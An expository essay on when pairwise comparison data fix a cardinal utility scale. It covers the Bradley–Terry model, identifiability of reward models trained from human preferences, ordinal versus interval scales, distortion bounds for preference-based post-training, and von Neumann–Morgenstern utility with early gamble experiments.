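# When comparison data pins down a cardinal utility scale

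## Utility numbers and the changes that leave the data the same

A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Economists, psychologists and the builders of language models estimate such functions from comparisons. People pick the better of two options, and a statistical procedure turns many such picks into numbers. Everyone agrees that the numbers rank the options, but there is dispute over whether they also show how much better one option is than another. Utility is ordinal if only the order of the numbers is meaningful, and cardinal if the differences between them can also be compared. The distinction matters when someone does arithmetic on the numbers, such as averaging them.

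Suppose three answers are written for a prompt that asks why the sky is blue. Answer A is wrong and hard to follow, answer B gets the physics right but is just as hard to follow, and answer C is both right and clear. When a hundred people compare each pair, 88 prefer B to A, 73 prefer C to B, and 95 prefer C to A. The majorities rank C above B and B above A, but they don't show whether the improvement from A to B is twice the improvement from B to C. The counts seem to contain more information, since 88 is a more lopsided result than 73, but calculating the ratio of the improvements from them requires a formula that assumes something about how people choose.

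### From comparisons to scores

The utility of answer A is written u(A), and the utility gap between B and A is u(B) − u(A). The choice probability P(B,A) is how often people choose B over A when the same comparison is repeated many times, and the 88 votes out of 100 are an estimate of it. A link function is the increasing curve that turns a utility gap into a choice probability. It gives one half for a gap of zero and approaches one as the gap grows. How quickly it rises depends on the noise level, which is the size of the random part of choice compared with the utility gaps. A rater with a low noise level picks the better answer nearly every time, even when the gap is small. The inverse of the noise level is the rater's sensitivity, written beta_k for rater k.

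The most common formula of this kind is the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the history that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, give. Its link function is the logistic curve:

P(a,b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(a) − u(b))))

Equivalently, the log-odds of a choice equal the utility gap. The natural logarithm of the odds is about 2 for 88 to 12 and about 1 for 73 to 27. So utilities of 0, 2 and 3 for A, B and C fit the first two counts, and the improvement from A to B is twice the improvement from B to C. These utilities also predict that about 95 people in 100 will prefer C to A, which matches the third count. The model could have failed to match it, because it has only two gaps to fit three frequencies. For n options, as Fang and colleagues point out, there are n(n − 1)/2 frequencies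 to match and only n − 1 free utilities. Still, a good fit on three answers is weak support for the logistic curve in particular. The same survey covers models that use a normal curve instead, and a 2026 model by Song and colleagues that leaves the link function unspecified.

A reward model is a network trained, usually on comparisons, to score responses to prompts. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the standard recipe. Developers take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it on pairs of responses in which a rater has chosen one over the other. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the rater's choice, which depends only on the difference between the two scores. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made the recipe standard, this stage used 33,000 prompts. The language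 model under training, called the policy, then produces responses, the reward model scores them in place of the rater, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A KL penalty with weight beta reduces the reward as the policy moves away from the reference policy, the model from which training started. Newer recipes also use rewards that a program can check, such as the correctness of a mathematical answer. The last stage for DeepSeek R1 combined these with reward-model scores.

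### What could change without a trace

To find out how much a set of data determines, we can list the transformations of the utilities that leave the data unchanged. The data cannot determine anything that those transformations change. For example, adding 5 to all three utilities above leaves every gap, and so every Bradley–Terry probability, the same. No number of comparisons could therefore determine whether C's utility is 3 or 8.

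In *Basic Measurement Theory*, Suppes and Zinnes (1963) say that measurement has two basic problems, showing that numbers of the desired kind exist and showing how nearly unique they are. Their standard illustration is temperature. A thermometer fixes neither the zero nor the size of a degree, so a day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10. In Fahrenheit, the same two days are at 68 and 50. But if one rise in temperature is twice another in Celsius, it is also twice the other in Fahrenheit.

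For reward learning the idea has an exact form, due to Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Call the true reward function R*. A data source is a function f, and the learner observes f(R*). Even with unlimited data, the learner can do no better than arrive at some reward function R′ for which f(R′) = f(R*). All reward functions that produce the same data therefore form one group, and the learner may end up anywhere in it. A use of the reward is a second function, g, whose output might be a ranking of the answers or the best policy. Ending up at R′ does no harm if g(R′) = g(R*). The data suffice for the use when, for every pair of reward functions,

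f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For data to determine the result of a use, every transformation of the reward that leaves the data the same must also leave that result the same. A data source determines the reward "up to" a set of transformations when those transformations, and no others, leave the data the same. Utilities are then said to be identified up to that set, which means that unlimited data would determine them except for those transformations.

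Suppose the data on the three answers consist of the majority verdicts alone. The utilities 0, 2, 3 and their squares 0, 4, 9 both fit. If the use is to return the best answer, the choice between the two sets is harmless, since C comes out on top in both. Now suppose the use is to choose between a policy that always returns B and one that returns A or C on the toss of a coin. With the first set the policies average 2 and 1.5, and B wins. With the squares they average 4 and 4.5, and the coin toss wins. Majority verdicts are enough for one purpose and too little for the other, which is why "are these utilities cardinal?" is often less useful than asking what somebody wants to do with them. (Training methods have invariances of their own, and these differ from method to method.)

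Noisy raters can be more informative than perfect ones. A rater who never errs picks B over A every time and C over B every time, whether the gaps in utility are tiny or huge. If errors become more frequent as the gap shrinks, in the way the logistic curve prescribes, their frequency reveals the size of the gap. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons with this kind of noise provide strictly more information about the reward than error-free comparisons. They add that the result depends heavily on the exact structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise would not have the same effect.

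It also assumes unlimited data, with each pair compared many times. Actual preference datasets typically contain a single comparison for any two responses to a prompt, as *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) notes, so nobody observes a frequency like 88 out of 100. Any such frequencies implied by a reward model's scores come from generalising across similar pairs. If C wins every comparison, it has no finite best-fitting Bradley–Terry utility. And if the answers fall into two groups that no rater ever compares with each other, raising every utility in one group by the same amount doesn't change the fit. *ResponseRank* (2025) concludes that a reward model's scores can be meaningfully compared only between items, or features of items, that similar training comparisons connect.

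### Four classes of change

Four classes of transformation cover most of what follows. The table applies an example of each to the utilities 0, 2, 3.

| Changes that leave the data the same | Example | Result for A, B, C | First gap, second gap | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any strictly increasing function | Square each utility | 0, 4, 9 | 4, 5 | Ordinal |
| Positive affine | Multiply by 10, add 5 | 5, 25, 35 | 20, 10 | Interval |
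| Translation only | Add 5 | 5, 7, 8 | 2, 1 | Interval with a fixed unit |
| Rescaling only | Multiply by 10 | 0, 20, 30 | 20, 10 | Ratio |

The psychologist Stevens named the ordinal, interval and ratio scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946) and described which statistics one may properly compute on each.

On an ordinal scale, the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities have no meaning. Squaring changed the first improvement from twice the size of the second to four-fifths of it, and other increasing functions can produce any positive ratio. Majority verdicts and error-free choices determine utilities only on an ordinal scale. Outside psychology, the textbook example of such a scale is Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, which ranks minerals by which ones scratch which others.

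A positive affine transformation multiplies all utilities by one positive number and adds one constant. It preserves ratios of gaps between utilities, so "twice the improvement" is meaningful on an interval scale, and economists call a utility cardinal in this sense. Ratios of the utilities themselves can change. In the table, C's utility is 1.5 times B's before the change and 1.4 times B's after it. Choices between gambles determine utilities up to a positive affine transformation if people rank gambles by their expected utility. For example, someone with the utilities 0, 2, 3 is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble that gives C with probability two-thirds and A otherwise, because both are worth 2. The person is still indifferent after the change, because both are then worth 25.

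In the Bradley–Terry model as written above, adding the same constant to every utility is the only change that leaves the predicted choices the same. Doubling the utilities from 0, 2, 3 to 0, 4, 6 would raise the predicted share for B over A from 88 to 98 per cent, and the share for C over B from 73 to 88, a change that enough raters would reveal. Suppes and Zinnes call this a difference scale. Its unit comes from a convention in the formula, which sets the noise level to 1. With the noise level written in, the choice probability depends on the utility gap divided by the noise level. Utilities of 0, 4, 6 with a noise level of 2 then predict exactly the same choices as 0, 2, 3 with a noise level of 1. So if the noise level is unknown, the utilities are identified only up to positive affine transformations. A gap of 2 measures the improvement relative to the rater's own inconsistency, so the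 same gap from a careful rater and a careless one need not represent the same improvement.

When zero has a meaning but the unit does not, rescaling is the only change that leaves the data the same. This is true of attribute weights, since a weight of zero means that the attribute makes no difference. With a weight of 2 on accuracy and 1 on clarity, the three answers again get 0, 2 and 3. If the noise level is 1, multiplying it and both weights by 10 predicts the same choices, and accuracy still counts for twice as much as clarity. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fits such weights together with a noise level, and fixes the scale by making the weights add up to 1. In this example, the weights would be two-thirds and one-third, with a noise level of one-third.

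These classes don't cover every case. Suppose raters could say which of two improvements was larger, but not by how much. The utilities 0, 2, 3 and 0, 5, 6 would both fit their answers, although the first improvement is twice the second in one set and five times the second in the other.

The relative sizes of improvements also depend on which numbers we call utilities. The Bradley–Terry model can be written equivalently by giving each option a positive strength v, where v is the exponential of u, and setting P(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)). The strengths of A, B and C are then 1, 7.4 and 20.1, and they predict every choice exactly as well as the u values 0, 2 and 3. Only rescaling the strengths leaves these predictions the same, so they form a ratio scale. The differences between the strengths are 6.4 and 12.7, which makes the second improvement about twice the first, whereas in u it is half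 the first. Suppes and Zinnes set out six such ways of attaching numbers to the same comparison data, with scale types that vary accordingly, and conclude that only computational convenience decides among them. That is hard to dispute as mathematics, so anyone who takes the differences between 0, 2 and 3 as the true sizes of the improvements needs a reason from outside the fit for using u rather than v.

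### Five positions

On one view, comparisons between sure options establish only an order, and anything more comes from the analyst's model. On a second, the distances between utilities can be inferred from gambles, using the risks people will run to reach a better option. On a third, choice frequencies already measure utility gaps, provided that one link function holds for all pairs, an assumption known as the Fechner model or strong utility. On a fourth, trade-offs reveal distances without risk or noise. If accuracy and clarity contribute separately to the value of an answer, the amount of clarity that people give up for each step in accuracy shows which steps are equal. The fifth view keeps the shared link function but holds that its shape need not be known, because with a rich enough set of options the data determine the utilities up to a positive affine transformation.

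They disagree first about whether inconsistency in choice can measure how much better one answer is than another. Holders of the third and fifth positions think it can. Critics reply that people may choose just as consistently between answers that differ trivially as between answers that differ in something important, and *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* makes this objection to reward models. Those who do trust choice frequencies then have to show that the same link function and noise level hold across pairs and raters, or at least that departures from this do little damage. Frequencies and gambles may also give different results. A person might choose C over B as reliably as B over A, yet accept a far larger risk to get from A to B than from B to C. The two improvements would then be equal according to the frequencies but not the gambles, and the definition of a utility function does not settle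 which of them measures "how much better".

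## The case that comparisons reveal only an order

The oldest of the five positions comes from economics. Marshall, Walras, Edgeworth and most of their contemporaries treated utility as a quantity that someone with enough facts could measure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto replaced this quantity with a scale of preferences. In *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value*, Hicks and Allen (1934) rebuilt the theory of consumer demand on that basis. Hicks, who wrote the first part, thought none of Pareto's contributions was more important than the "immeasurability of utility", and he insisted that Pareto had demonstrated it from the facts of conduct.

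### Any increasing function will do

Suppose that a person always picks the option with the higher utility u, and let f be any strictly increasing function. Then

f(u(a)) > f(u(b)) exactly when u(a) > u(b),

so f(u) predicts the same choice as u from every pair. Conversely, if u and v both explain all the person's choices, they put the options in the same order, ties included, and v is therefore an increasing function of u. This is why error-free choices determine utilities only on an ordinal scale.

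Hicks gives the example of five positions in a row, where a person prefers each position to the one before. We can number them 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, or 1, 2, 4, 5, 7. The second step is as large as the first in one series, five-thirds as large in the next and twice as large in the last. The person's behaviour fits all three series equally well. More comparisons of the same kind would not settle the sizes of the steps, since a new option that falls between the second and third positions can take any number between theirs.

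An ordinalist can grant that people feel some preferences more strongly than others. The ordinalist claims only that choices don't reveal this strength, so no choice could confirm or refute a statement about how much better one option is than another. Consumer theory also turned out to need little of the information about strength that it gave up. Take someone who has 2 loaves and 6 eggs, and whose utility is the number of loaves times the number of eggs. The marginal utility of bread, meaning the rate at which utility rises with more of it, is 6 and stays the same as loaves accumulate. If we square the utility function, the marginal utility of bread becomes 144 and rises with more loaves. If we take the logarithm instead, it becomes 0.5 and falls. All three functions describe the same choices, so choices cannot tell us whether the marginal utility of bread diminishes. But under all three,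 this person would trade a little bread for eggs at a rate of three eggs per loaf, because squaring or taking the logarithm multiplies the marginal utilities of bread and eggs by the same factor, which cancels from their ratio. Hicks and Allen call this rate the marginal rate of substitution. A shopper facing market prices adjusts purchases until it equals the ratio of the prices, and the theory of demand can start from that condition.

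Edgeworth had objected that theories of public finance and of industrial conciliation depended on measurable utility. Hicks replied that economists could readmit those theories as special cases resting on "a particular ethical postulate". Judging a tax that hurts one person and helps another requires weighing the loss against the gain, and neither person's choices show how to do that. The same problem arises with a single rater who has ranked the answers to each of many prompts. If improving the answer to one prompt means worsening the answer to another, the rankings don't show whether the gain outweighs the loss.

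### A compromise that loses by rank

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, describe a language model as a set of answering strategies learned in pretraining and a rule that assigns each query to one of them. Further training can change the rule but cannot add strategies. Their smallest example has three queries and three strategies, and the model cannot distinguish the queries, so it must use one strategy for all of them. The following utilities satisfy the example's conditions. The Borda count, a voting rule, gives each strategy two points for every query on which it ranks first and one point for every query on which it ranks second.

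| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3 |

Strategy C has the highest total utility, but it never ranks first, and the Borda count selects A.

Ordinary reward modelling makes the same choice. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that with unlimited comparisons and a free score for each response, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda scores, which measure how often each response beats a randomly drawn rival. This happens because the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to the observed one, and the predicted rate rises with the score. In the example, A beats each rival on two queries out of three, and C beats B on two out of three, so the fitted scores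 are about 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. C is the best of the three responses, but the fit places it exactly halfway between A and B on what looks like an interval scale.

Another voting rule would not solve the problem. If C's utility is lowered to 0.1 on every query, the rankings and fitted scores stay the same, but C's total drops to 0.3. A rule that uses only rankings must give the same answer in both cases. If it picks C, it gets 0.3 in the second case, where A would have given 2. A is the more cautious choice here, because C's total is 1.3 times A's in the first case, while A's total is 6.7 times C's in the second.

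Zhao and colleagues suspect that backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck and revise its reasoning, is a compromise of this sort, wasteful on easy problems but valuable on hard ones. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash answer each question from mathematics and reasoning benchmarks ten times, then paired a correct answer that backtracked with a correct one that did not. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human rater, chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs. It still did so when they compared the shortest answer of each kind, so length alone does not explain the preference. But because every answer was correct, the test left out cases where backtracking turns a wrong answer into a right one. The experiment supports the claim that backtracking loses pairwise comparisons, but it cannot show that backtracking has the highest total utility.

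### How large the loss can be

Distortion measures how much a decision-maker loses by having rankings instead of utilities. It is the average utility of the best achievable outcome divided by the average utility of the outcome a method picks, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the data. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues trace the measure to Procaccia and Rosenschein, who defined it in 2006 for settings such as elections, where voters report rankings and the aim is the highest total utility.

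The worst case is infinitely bad unless something limits the utilities. Multiplying all the utilities on query 3 by a thousand changes no ranking, but it raises B's total to 1,000 while A's stays at 2. The classic results therefore restrict the utilities, for example by requiring each voter's to add up to 1. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) lists several restrictions that researchers have used.

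Zhao and colleagues put queries in the place of voters. Their Theorem 3.3 covers any pretrained model with m strategies and any training algorithm that learns only from comparisons. It assumes that the number of queries is much larger than the number of strategies and the number of internal states by which the model tells queries apart. Even when the comparisons are free of error and cover every pair of strategies on every query, there is some utility function for which the best model that training could have produced beats the model it does produce by a factor of at least a constant times √m. This holds even if the utilities on each query must add up to 1.

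A simple case of the construction has 100 strategies, a model that treats all queries alike, and queries split into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 ranks first for queries in the first group, strategy 2 ranks first for those in the second, and so on, with the remaining strategies in a fixed order. The algorithm uses these rankings to choose a mixture of strategies. The mixture uses at least one of the first ten strategies, say strategy 7, no more than a tenth of the time.

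We fix the utilities only at this point. For queries in the seventh group, strategy 7 is worth 1 and the others next to nothing. For all other queries, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that preserve the rankings. A model that always used strategy 7 would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109. The trained model averages at most 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019, which is worse by a factor of 5.7. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the factor is about 51. If the model can distinguish some queries, the proof has one more step. When we assign enough queries to groups at random, every group is spread almost evenly over the classes that the model can distinguish, and the argument applies within each class.

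Because the construction uses the utilities on which the algorithm does worst, it doesn't estimate the loss on the queries people actually send. It does show that no algorithm, even with unlimited error-free comparisons, can guarantee a result within a factor of the best that stays fixed however many strategies a model has. But Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that adding some numerical ratings is enough to keep distortion below a constant, and the number needed grows only as the square of log m.

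Noise might seem to offer a way out, since errors that become rarer as the gap grows carry information about its size. Many developers throw this information away, as Halpern and colleagues note, by reducing several raters' labels to a majority vote before they fit the reward model. Zhao and colleagues argue that keeping it may not be enough. In their Theorem 3.4, strategy i beats strategy j on a query with probability

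u(i) / (u(i) + u(j)).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with the utilities themselves as the strengths, called linear scores. The win rates now determine the ratio of the utilities on each query, but not how utilities compare across queries. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 produce a 90 per cent win rate, and so do utilities of 0.009 and 0.001, although the gap between the utilities is a hundred times larger in the first case. The guaranteed factor is lost again, and the worst-case loss grows in proportion to m instead of √m.

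The theorem again requires far more queries than strategies or internal states. The utilities must lie between 0 and 1, but their total can differ between queries, and the result depends on this. If they had to add up to 1 on every query, the ratios would determine them completely and an algorithm with unlimited data could find the best model. The larger loss therefore comes from allowing more utility functions. Queries outside the neglected group can now be worth almost nothing, whereas before each strategy on them had to be worth about 1/m, so the proof can use up to m groups.

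Reward models also do not assume linear scores. In the usual Bradley–Terry model, the win rates on a query determine utilities up to an additive constant. That constant shifts every model's average utility equally, so it cannot change which model is best. Theorem 3.4 therefore does not overturn the earlier positive results for the usual model, which Zhao and colleagues say assume exponential scores. Their theorem shows how much depends on whether the strengths or their logarithms count as the utilities, since only the logarithms give all queries a common unit.

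### Two models and two prompts

Whitfill and Slocum prove a related result in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. In their example, one model corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and another improves the spelling and style of the answers to two other prompts. The second model wins on two prompts out of three. If the medical correction is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, the first model is better, by 100 to 0.4. If the first prompt had been about something trivial and the correction worth only 0.3, the labels would have been identical, but the second model would have been better, by 0.4 to 0.3.

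Their Theorem 4.1 concerns algorithms that receive only ordinal labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt is better. No such algorithm picks the most preferred feasible model for every set of feasible models and every preference over models. The proof uses a case with only two feasible models, which differ on two prompts. The first model is better on one prompt and the second is better on the other. Two developers agree about which response is better on each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they prefer different models. Their labels are the same, so the algorithm returns the same model to both, which is the wrong model for one of them. This is a failure of identification, so collecting more labels would not help.

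Whitfill and Slocum also work out what the developer needs beyond an order. If preferences over models satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, the developer ranks models by their expected reward, summed over prompts. Two reward functions then represent the same preferences exactly when one can be obtained from the other by multiplying by a positive number, which must be the same for every prompt, and adding a constant, which may differ between prompts. Ordinal labels therefore lack a common unit across prompts, which Whitfill and Slocum try to supply by asking raters what each improvement is worth in money.

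Theorem 4.1 doesn't quantify the loss, so in that respect it is much weaker than the √m bound, but it is harder for an ordinalist to dismiss. A strict ordinalist can answer the table above by denying that a total utility of 2.6 means anything, in which case nobody has lost anything by choosing A. Zhao and colleagues accept that talk of an optimum presupposes a utility with magnitudes. The proof of Theorem 4.1, however, assumes only that a developer prefers one model to another, which an ordinalist can accept.

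### When an order is enough

Both impossibility results depend on which models are feasible. If training could choose the response to each prompt independently, total reward would be greatest when the reward on each prompt is greatest, so the developer would need to know only which response ranks first on each prompt. A model that could tell the three queries in the table apart would use A on the first two and B on the third, for a total of 3, which is more than the compromise achieves. In the medical example, the best model would combine the correction with both improvements in style.

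Theorem 4.1 allows any feasible set, including a pair of models chosen to force a trade-off. It shows that ordinal labels fail for some feasible sets, but they still succeed whenever one feasible model has the best response to every prompt. Zhao and colleagues derive the trade-off from limited capacity, because the model has too few internal states to treat every query individually. In the general version of their bound, the guaranteed loss shrinks as the number of internal states grows and disappears by the time there are as many states as queries.

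Gölz and colleagues explicitly assume the favourable case, in which the model is flexible enough to adopt the best distribution of responses to each prompt, and they note that this assumption is common in the literature. Whitfill and Slocum offer some evidence against it. They followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but on 27 per cent of the examples it ended higher than it began. Training evidently improved the model on some prompts at the expense of others, though some feasible model might have improved on all of them. Knowing only the order of responses is also not enough when there is a KL penalty, because how far the policy should move towards a better response depends on how much better it is.

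A second experiment suggests that an order is often enough when there are few trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum asked raters to choose between two models that differed on only three prompts, then checked whether DPO, trained on the same raters' labels for individual responses, favoured the model they had chosen. It did so in 83 per cent of 401 cases, and a version that used the money values did so in 90 per cent. The result is only weak evidence about models that must trade off thousands of prompts.

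If raters disagree, choosing each response separately no longer suffices, because the raters' interests conflict within a single prompt. Gölz and colleagues explain that when choices are error-free, the loss must again grow as the square root of the number of responses, because a vote looks the same whether the voter cares a great deal or is only breaking a tie. Noise partly helps, because when each rater follows a Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, the best achievable distortion stops growing with the number of responses. But if each rater supplies only one comparison, the distortion still cannot be lower than about half the raters' sensitivity, or roughly 2.5 for a sensitivity of 5. Many comparisons from one set of utilities would bring it down to 1.

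The remaining loss occurs because the link function is curved. Suppose seven raters in ten favour the first of two responses by a utility gap of 1, and the other three favour the second by a gap of 3. With a logistic link and a noise level of 1, the first response wins 53 per cent of the comparisons, although the second is better by 0.2 on average. Raters who all favoured the first response by 0.1 would produce the same 53 per cent. Halpern and colleagues show that this ambiguity arises with every link function that is not a straight line, even with only two responses.

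All these results concern comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Asking a developer which of two whole models to release would also yield only a comparison, but that comparison would settle the medical example. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a rater might need weeks to choose between two leading models. But a model assigns probabilities to responses, so a choice between models is a choice between gambles, and Whitfill and Slocum derive rewards with a common unit from an order over gambles. The ordinalist argument is sound for options with certain outcomes, but it leaves open how much an order over richer options can reveal.

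## The case that choices between gambles fix a scale

A person's ranking of gambles can fix a cardinal utility scale, which a ranking of sure options cannot do. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern made this argument in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and proved it in the 1947 edition. If a person's preferences between gambles satisfy a few axioms, the person ranks gambles by expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. The axioms make these utilities unique up to a positive affine transformation.

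Averaging utilities was an old idea. In an eighteenth-century letter quoted in Fishburn's *Expected Utility* (1988), Gabriel Cramer explained that people with common sense value money by the utility they can get from it. Cramer started from a utility for money and used it to evaluate gambles, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences between gambles and derived the utilities.

### The axioms and the construction

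Let L, M and N be gambles, each a list of outcomes with probabilities that add up to 1. A sure outcome counts as a gamble with a single entry. L ≽ M means that the person finds L at least as good as M, and L ~ M means that the person finds them equally good. The mixture pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. The four axioms are:

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L. The person can compare any two gambles.
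- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p for which M ~ pL + (1 − p)N. Nothing is so bad that the person would refuse even the smallest risk of it for a real improvement.
- Independence: for any N and any p greater than 0, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N. Mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.

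The argument depends mostly on independence. The rationale for independence is that if a coin toss will give N on heads whatever the person chooses, only what happens on tails can matter to the choice.

To build the scale, we give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The utility of any outcome x in between is the probability p at which x for certain is exactly as good as a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

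Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* gives an example with three outcomes, $500, $600 and $1,000. A person chooses between $600 for certain and a gamble between the other two amounts. Suppose the person takes the $600 when the chance of $1,000 is 50 per cent and takes the gamble when it is 70 per cent. The switch lies between those chances, and each further question can halve the range, so ten more questions would locate it to within a fiftieth of a percentage point. If the switch comes at 60 per cent, the utilities of the three amounts are 0, 0.6 and 1, so the step in utility from $500 to $600 is one and a half times as large as the step from $600 to $1,000. We can work this out by asking only which of two options the person thinks is better, without asking how large any step is.

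The same numbers predict choices between other gambles. For example, one gamble gives an even chance of $600 or $1,000. By independence, we can replace the $600 with the gamble the person finds equally good, a 0.6 chance of $1,000 and otherwise $500. The result is a gamble between $500 and $1,000 in which the chance of $1,000 is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8. This is also the expected utility of the original gamble. We can reduce every gamble to a chance of the best outcome in this way, and a person who satisfies the axioms always prefers the higher chance.

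Now let v be any other set of utilities whose averages predict the same preferences. Since x is as good as a u(x) chance of the best outcome,

v(x) = u(x) v(best) + (1 − u(x)) v(worst) = v(worst) + [v(best) − v(worst)] u(x).

So v is a positive affine transformation of u. If we set the utilities of $500 and $1,000 at 5 and 15, the utility of $600 must be 11. Squaring the original utilities gives 0, 0.36 and 1, which keeps the order but doesn't match the person's choices. With these values, an even chance of $500 or $1,000 has an expected utility of 0.5, which is more than the 0.36 for $600, but the person preferred the $600.

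Moscati also describes a test that Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage proposed in 1948. Suppose the same person finds $1,000 exactly as good as a 20 per cent chance of $10,000 and otherwise $500. The utility of $10,000 is then 5, so $600 should be exactly as good as a 12 per cent chance of $10,000 and otherwise $500, because 0.12 × 5 = 0.6, the utility of $600. If it is not, the person does not maximise expected utility, and there are no longer grounds for treating the numbers as an interval scale.

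### What the scale measures

Economists disagreed about whether a utility step one and a half times as large matters one and a half times as much to the person. Until about 1950, the leading Americans in the debate treated von Neumann and Morgenstern's new utility function as interchangeable with the one economists had used for choices without risk. Within a few years, several of them had separated the two. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1954 that the old and new notions of measurable utility rest on different operations, so measuring one need not give the other. Savage warned the same year against confusing the new function with "the now almost obsolete notion of utility in riskless situations", as Quiggin recalls in *Expected utility* (2002). In a 1958 article quoted by Econlib, William Baumol called the new index "just an ordinal measure" in the older economists' sense. In *Games and Decisions*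 (1957), Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa listed it as a fallacy to infer that a person prefers one improvement more strongly than another because its utility gap is larger. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had themselves been modest, defining utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

The three amounts of money illustrate the case for this view. One person might feel that $600 is exactly halfway between $500 and $1,000 but dislike risk, and so insist on a 60 per cent chance of the $1,000 before gambling. Another might be indifferent to risk itself but care more about going from $500 to $600 than from $600 to $1,000. Both have the utilities 0, 0.6 and 1. If s is strength of preference, we can write u = φ(s), where φ is an increasing function expressing the person's attitude to risk. Choices between gambles determine u, but not how much of its shape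 comes from φ and how much from s.

Even the rule of averaging is partly a convention. The exponentials of the three utilities are 1, 1.82 and 2.72. If we value a gamble by the weighted geometric mean of these numbers instead of their weighted average, we predict the same choices, but the second step is now larger than the first (0.90 versus 0.82). The data do not determine which scale to use, just as they did not determine whether to use the Bradley–Terry strengths or their logarithms.

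John Harsanyi took the opposite view. From the 1950s onwards, he added up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to judge social welfare, and maintained that the risks people will take for an outcome reflect how important it is to them. The argument is most persuasive for even chances. Suppose a coin toss will give someone x on heads and y on tails, and the person would be equally happy with a lower prize x′ on heads and a higher prize y′ on tails. The person would be giving up the step from x′ to x in exchange for the step from y to y′, at equal odds. The natural conclusion is that the two steps matter equally to the person, since otherwise it would be hard to explain the indifference.

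But a dislike of risk could explain it, since the exchange may also widen or narrow the spread between the two prizes. The strength reading therefore needs the further premise that people have no attitude to risk beyond how much the outcomes matter to them. Choices between gambles cannot test this premise, because φ and s never appear separately in them, but a different kind of evidence could. *Preference intensity measurement*, a 1989 article on the sixty-year-old complaint that strength of preference has no substantive meaning, attributes much of the controversy to poor measurement procedures. It proposes checking the differences people express against their actual choices among naturally occurring options.

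For many purposes the premise is unnecessary. The economist David Friedman, in *In Defense of Cardinal Utility*, defends the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale on the ground that it gives some knowledge, though imperfect, of how people choose under uncertainty, whereas ordinal utility gives none. Quiggin's side could accept this defense, since it doesn't depend on any claim about strength of preference. A developer choosing between policies needs only u, but u is not enough to show that one response is a much greater improvement than another, or that one rater's gain outweighs another's loss.

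### Two experiments with small change

Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee were the first to measure utility on this plan with real gambles. According to Moscati's history of the experiment, they ran it at Harvard from February to May 1949 with ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard. Subjects received a dollar to play with at each session. The experimenters showed them a hand of poker dice and told them the odds of beating it. A subject could refuse the bet or roll five dice, winning a stated sum if the roll beat the hand and losing 5 cents if it did not.

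Mosteller and Nogee gave refusing a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents a utility of −1. They then varied the prize until the subject accepted the bet half the time, which they took to mean indifference. For a hand that the dice beat one time in six, indifference implies

(1/6) u(prize) + (5/6)(−1) = 0,

so the prize has a utility of 5. Seven hands, with odds from about 2 to 1 in the player's favour to about 101 to 1 against, gave them the sums of money with utilities of 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 101. They used inconsistency in choice only to find the point of indifference, and did not read the size of a utility gap from it.

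Mosteller and Nogee obtained utility curves for all but one of the subjects. The students tended to avoid risk and the guardsmen tended to seek it. They then used the curves to predict how subjects would respond to more complicated bets involving two hands at once. They wrote that the predictions were "not so good as might be hoped", but right in their general direction.

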